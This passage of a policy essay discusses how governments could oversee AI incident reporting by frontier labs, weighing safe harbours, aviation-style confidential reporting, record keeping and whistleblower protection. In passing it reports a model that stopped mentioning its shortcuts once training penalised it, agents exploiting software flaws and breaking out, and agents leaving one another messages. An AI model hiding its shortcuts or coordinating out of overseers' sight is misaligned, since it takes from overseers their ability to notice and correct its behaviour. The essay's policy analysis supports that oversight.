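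VandeHei compares the NSA's work on unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei considers the government's handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive. That may be right, but outsiders cannot judge decisions they have never heard about, or even tell whether the NSA asked for a pause.

Besides listing what they have examined, supervisors could publish a few things without exposing anything dangerous:

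- They could announce any breach of their own systems, and tell the affected labs within five days.
- They could record every request to pause work or withdraw a model, however informal, and publish the date and legal basis within a year.
- They could release old findings after three years unless the details would still help an attacker.

After any serious incident, an independent inspector should also review what supervisors did beforehand. US law already requires such a review when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. The inspector would need to see everything, including classified files, and could give legislators a fuller report than the public received.

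### Would people stop writing things down?

An engineer who thinks a sandbox is about to fail can say so in an email or ask a manager for a quick chat. If the email might end up with a regulator or in court, the lab's lawyers will prefer the chat. A Google model stopped mentioning its shortcuts when training penalised it for doing so, and staff might similarly stop writing down their concerns if doing so creates legal risk.

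Labs had good reason to worry in the autumn of 2026, because the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

Supervision could lead a lab to fix more problems even if it made staff write less candidly. As a rough illustration, suppose staff notice 100 problems a year and write down 80, and the lab fixes half of those, or 40. Supervisors then start reading the records and get the lab to fix 30% of the written problems it would otherwise have left, so it now fixes 65% of what staff write down. The lab would still fix at least as many problems as before if staff wrote down only 62. This estimate is slightly too pessimistic, since people also fix problems they have only talked about. But if supervisors read the records without getting anything fixed, even a slight loss of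 candour would do harm.

### The White House's offer to companies that report

On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months and possibly longer, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). Officials argued that the older standards might be discouraging companies from sharing important information. This approach was closer to the safe harbours that Kara recommends than the Force's threats against labs over late reports a month earlier.

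It is less clear who would benefit. Eastland describes an incentive for AI companies to report critical incidents. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which relays a think tank's summary, describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks if they report in good faith. That relief would cover Hugging Face more obviously than OpenAI.

In either case, agencies could ignore the task force's recommendation, and it would not stop a state attorney general or a private lawsuit. Twelve months also does little to reassure an engineer writing an email that a court might read in five years.

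The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection to some reports. Schlangen (2026) explains in *Clarifying Legal Protection for AI Agent Incident Reports* that the law can shield what a company shares from public disclosure, lawsuits and regulatory use. But this depends largely on what the report describes and which agency receives it first. Federal guidance from October encourages labs to brief NIST and the NSA but doesn't explain how either condition applies. The law fits a report about an agent exploiting a software flaw fairly well, but it may not fit a report about an agent filling in a public visa form. Schlangen wants the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice to add examples involving AI agents to their guidance, which they could do without waiting for Congress.

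Kolt and colleagues also proposed safe harbours in 2024, along with an unusual financial incentive. Labs would pay a deposit when they joined a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. They would receive other labs' safety information only if they contributed their own.

A permanent safe harbour should have limits. It could reduce a regulator's penalties for an event that the lab reported within, say, ten days of discovering it. It should not cover deliberate concealment or stop people harmed by an agent from claiming compensation. Under these rules, Google would have forfeited the protection by staying silent about its three break-ins for two months.

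### What aviation learned about confidential reports

In December 1974 an airliner descended too early because of a misunderstanding and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots and other aviation workers send reports to NASA instead of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* notes that NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees a report and sends the reporter proof of filing. A pilot who reports within ten days can use that proof to avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation, but accidents and crimes do not qualify.

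Denmark provides some evidence that such promises work. From 2001 its air traffic controllers had to report safety problems, and could be punished for staying silent but generally not for what they reported. In the first year, reports rose from about 15 to more than 900. Many were minor, but reports of aircraft flying too close together also rose, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Because the duty to report and the immunity were introduced together, it is unclear which contributed more to the increase.

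Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but with only six frontier labs, a detailed account of a strange incident would often identify the company, and perhaps the team. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the anonymity of reporters and the choice between regulators and other agencies as separate design decisions. Labs could therefore report by name to their government supervisor, while individual staff sent confidential reports to a body with no power to punish. That body could warn every lab about a faulty type of test without saying who had run it.

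### Making labs keep what they have

A duty to preserve records works best for records that computers create automatically, because nobody has to decide to be candid when a monitor logs an alert or a system saves an agent's transcript. GovAI recommends specifying what labs must keep. The SAFE proposal, which TinyFish says more than 120 organisations support, lists nine categories of evidence, including agents' prompts, permissions and tool calls, and the points at which a person approved an action.

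Under SAFE, the duty applies after a reportable event. That could be too late for a near miss that nobody recognises for weeks, so labs should keep basic logs by default, perhaps for a year. Anthropic found its three incidents in July only because it still had records of tests going back to April.

A rule that requires firms to keep records cannot make staff write down their opinions. US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion since 2021 because staff discussed business on private messaging apps and the firms kept no records. Even at a firm that obeys the rule, staff can talk in person and leave no record. The law could therefore give frank internal warnings more protection than it gives automatic logs. For example, it could bar a regulator from fining a lab solely on the basis of an engineer's warning, but allow a fine based on the lab's failure to investigate that warning.

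### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblower laws protect staff who speak up when their lab does not want to report. SB 53 forbids labs from retaliating against employees who tell the authorities about a danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must involve a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. An ordinary engineer who noticed AI agents leaving one another messages might not be protected. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but someone working in San Francisco might struggle to rely on them.

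After OpenAI's dismissals, staff at any lab may want to know exactly what they can say and to whom. A supervision law could protect any truthful answer to an official's question, whatever the employee's job and whether or not a reported danger turned out to be real. Confidentiality agreements should not apply to those conversations.

Staff need less courage to answer a supervisor's question than to make a complaint. If supervisors interviewed 30 people at a lab every quarter, chosen partly at random, managers would find it hard to tell who had raised a concern. An official who visited only after receiving a tip would expose the source.
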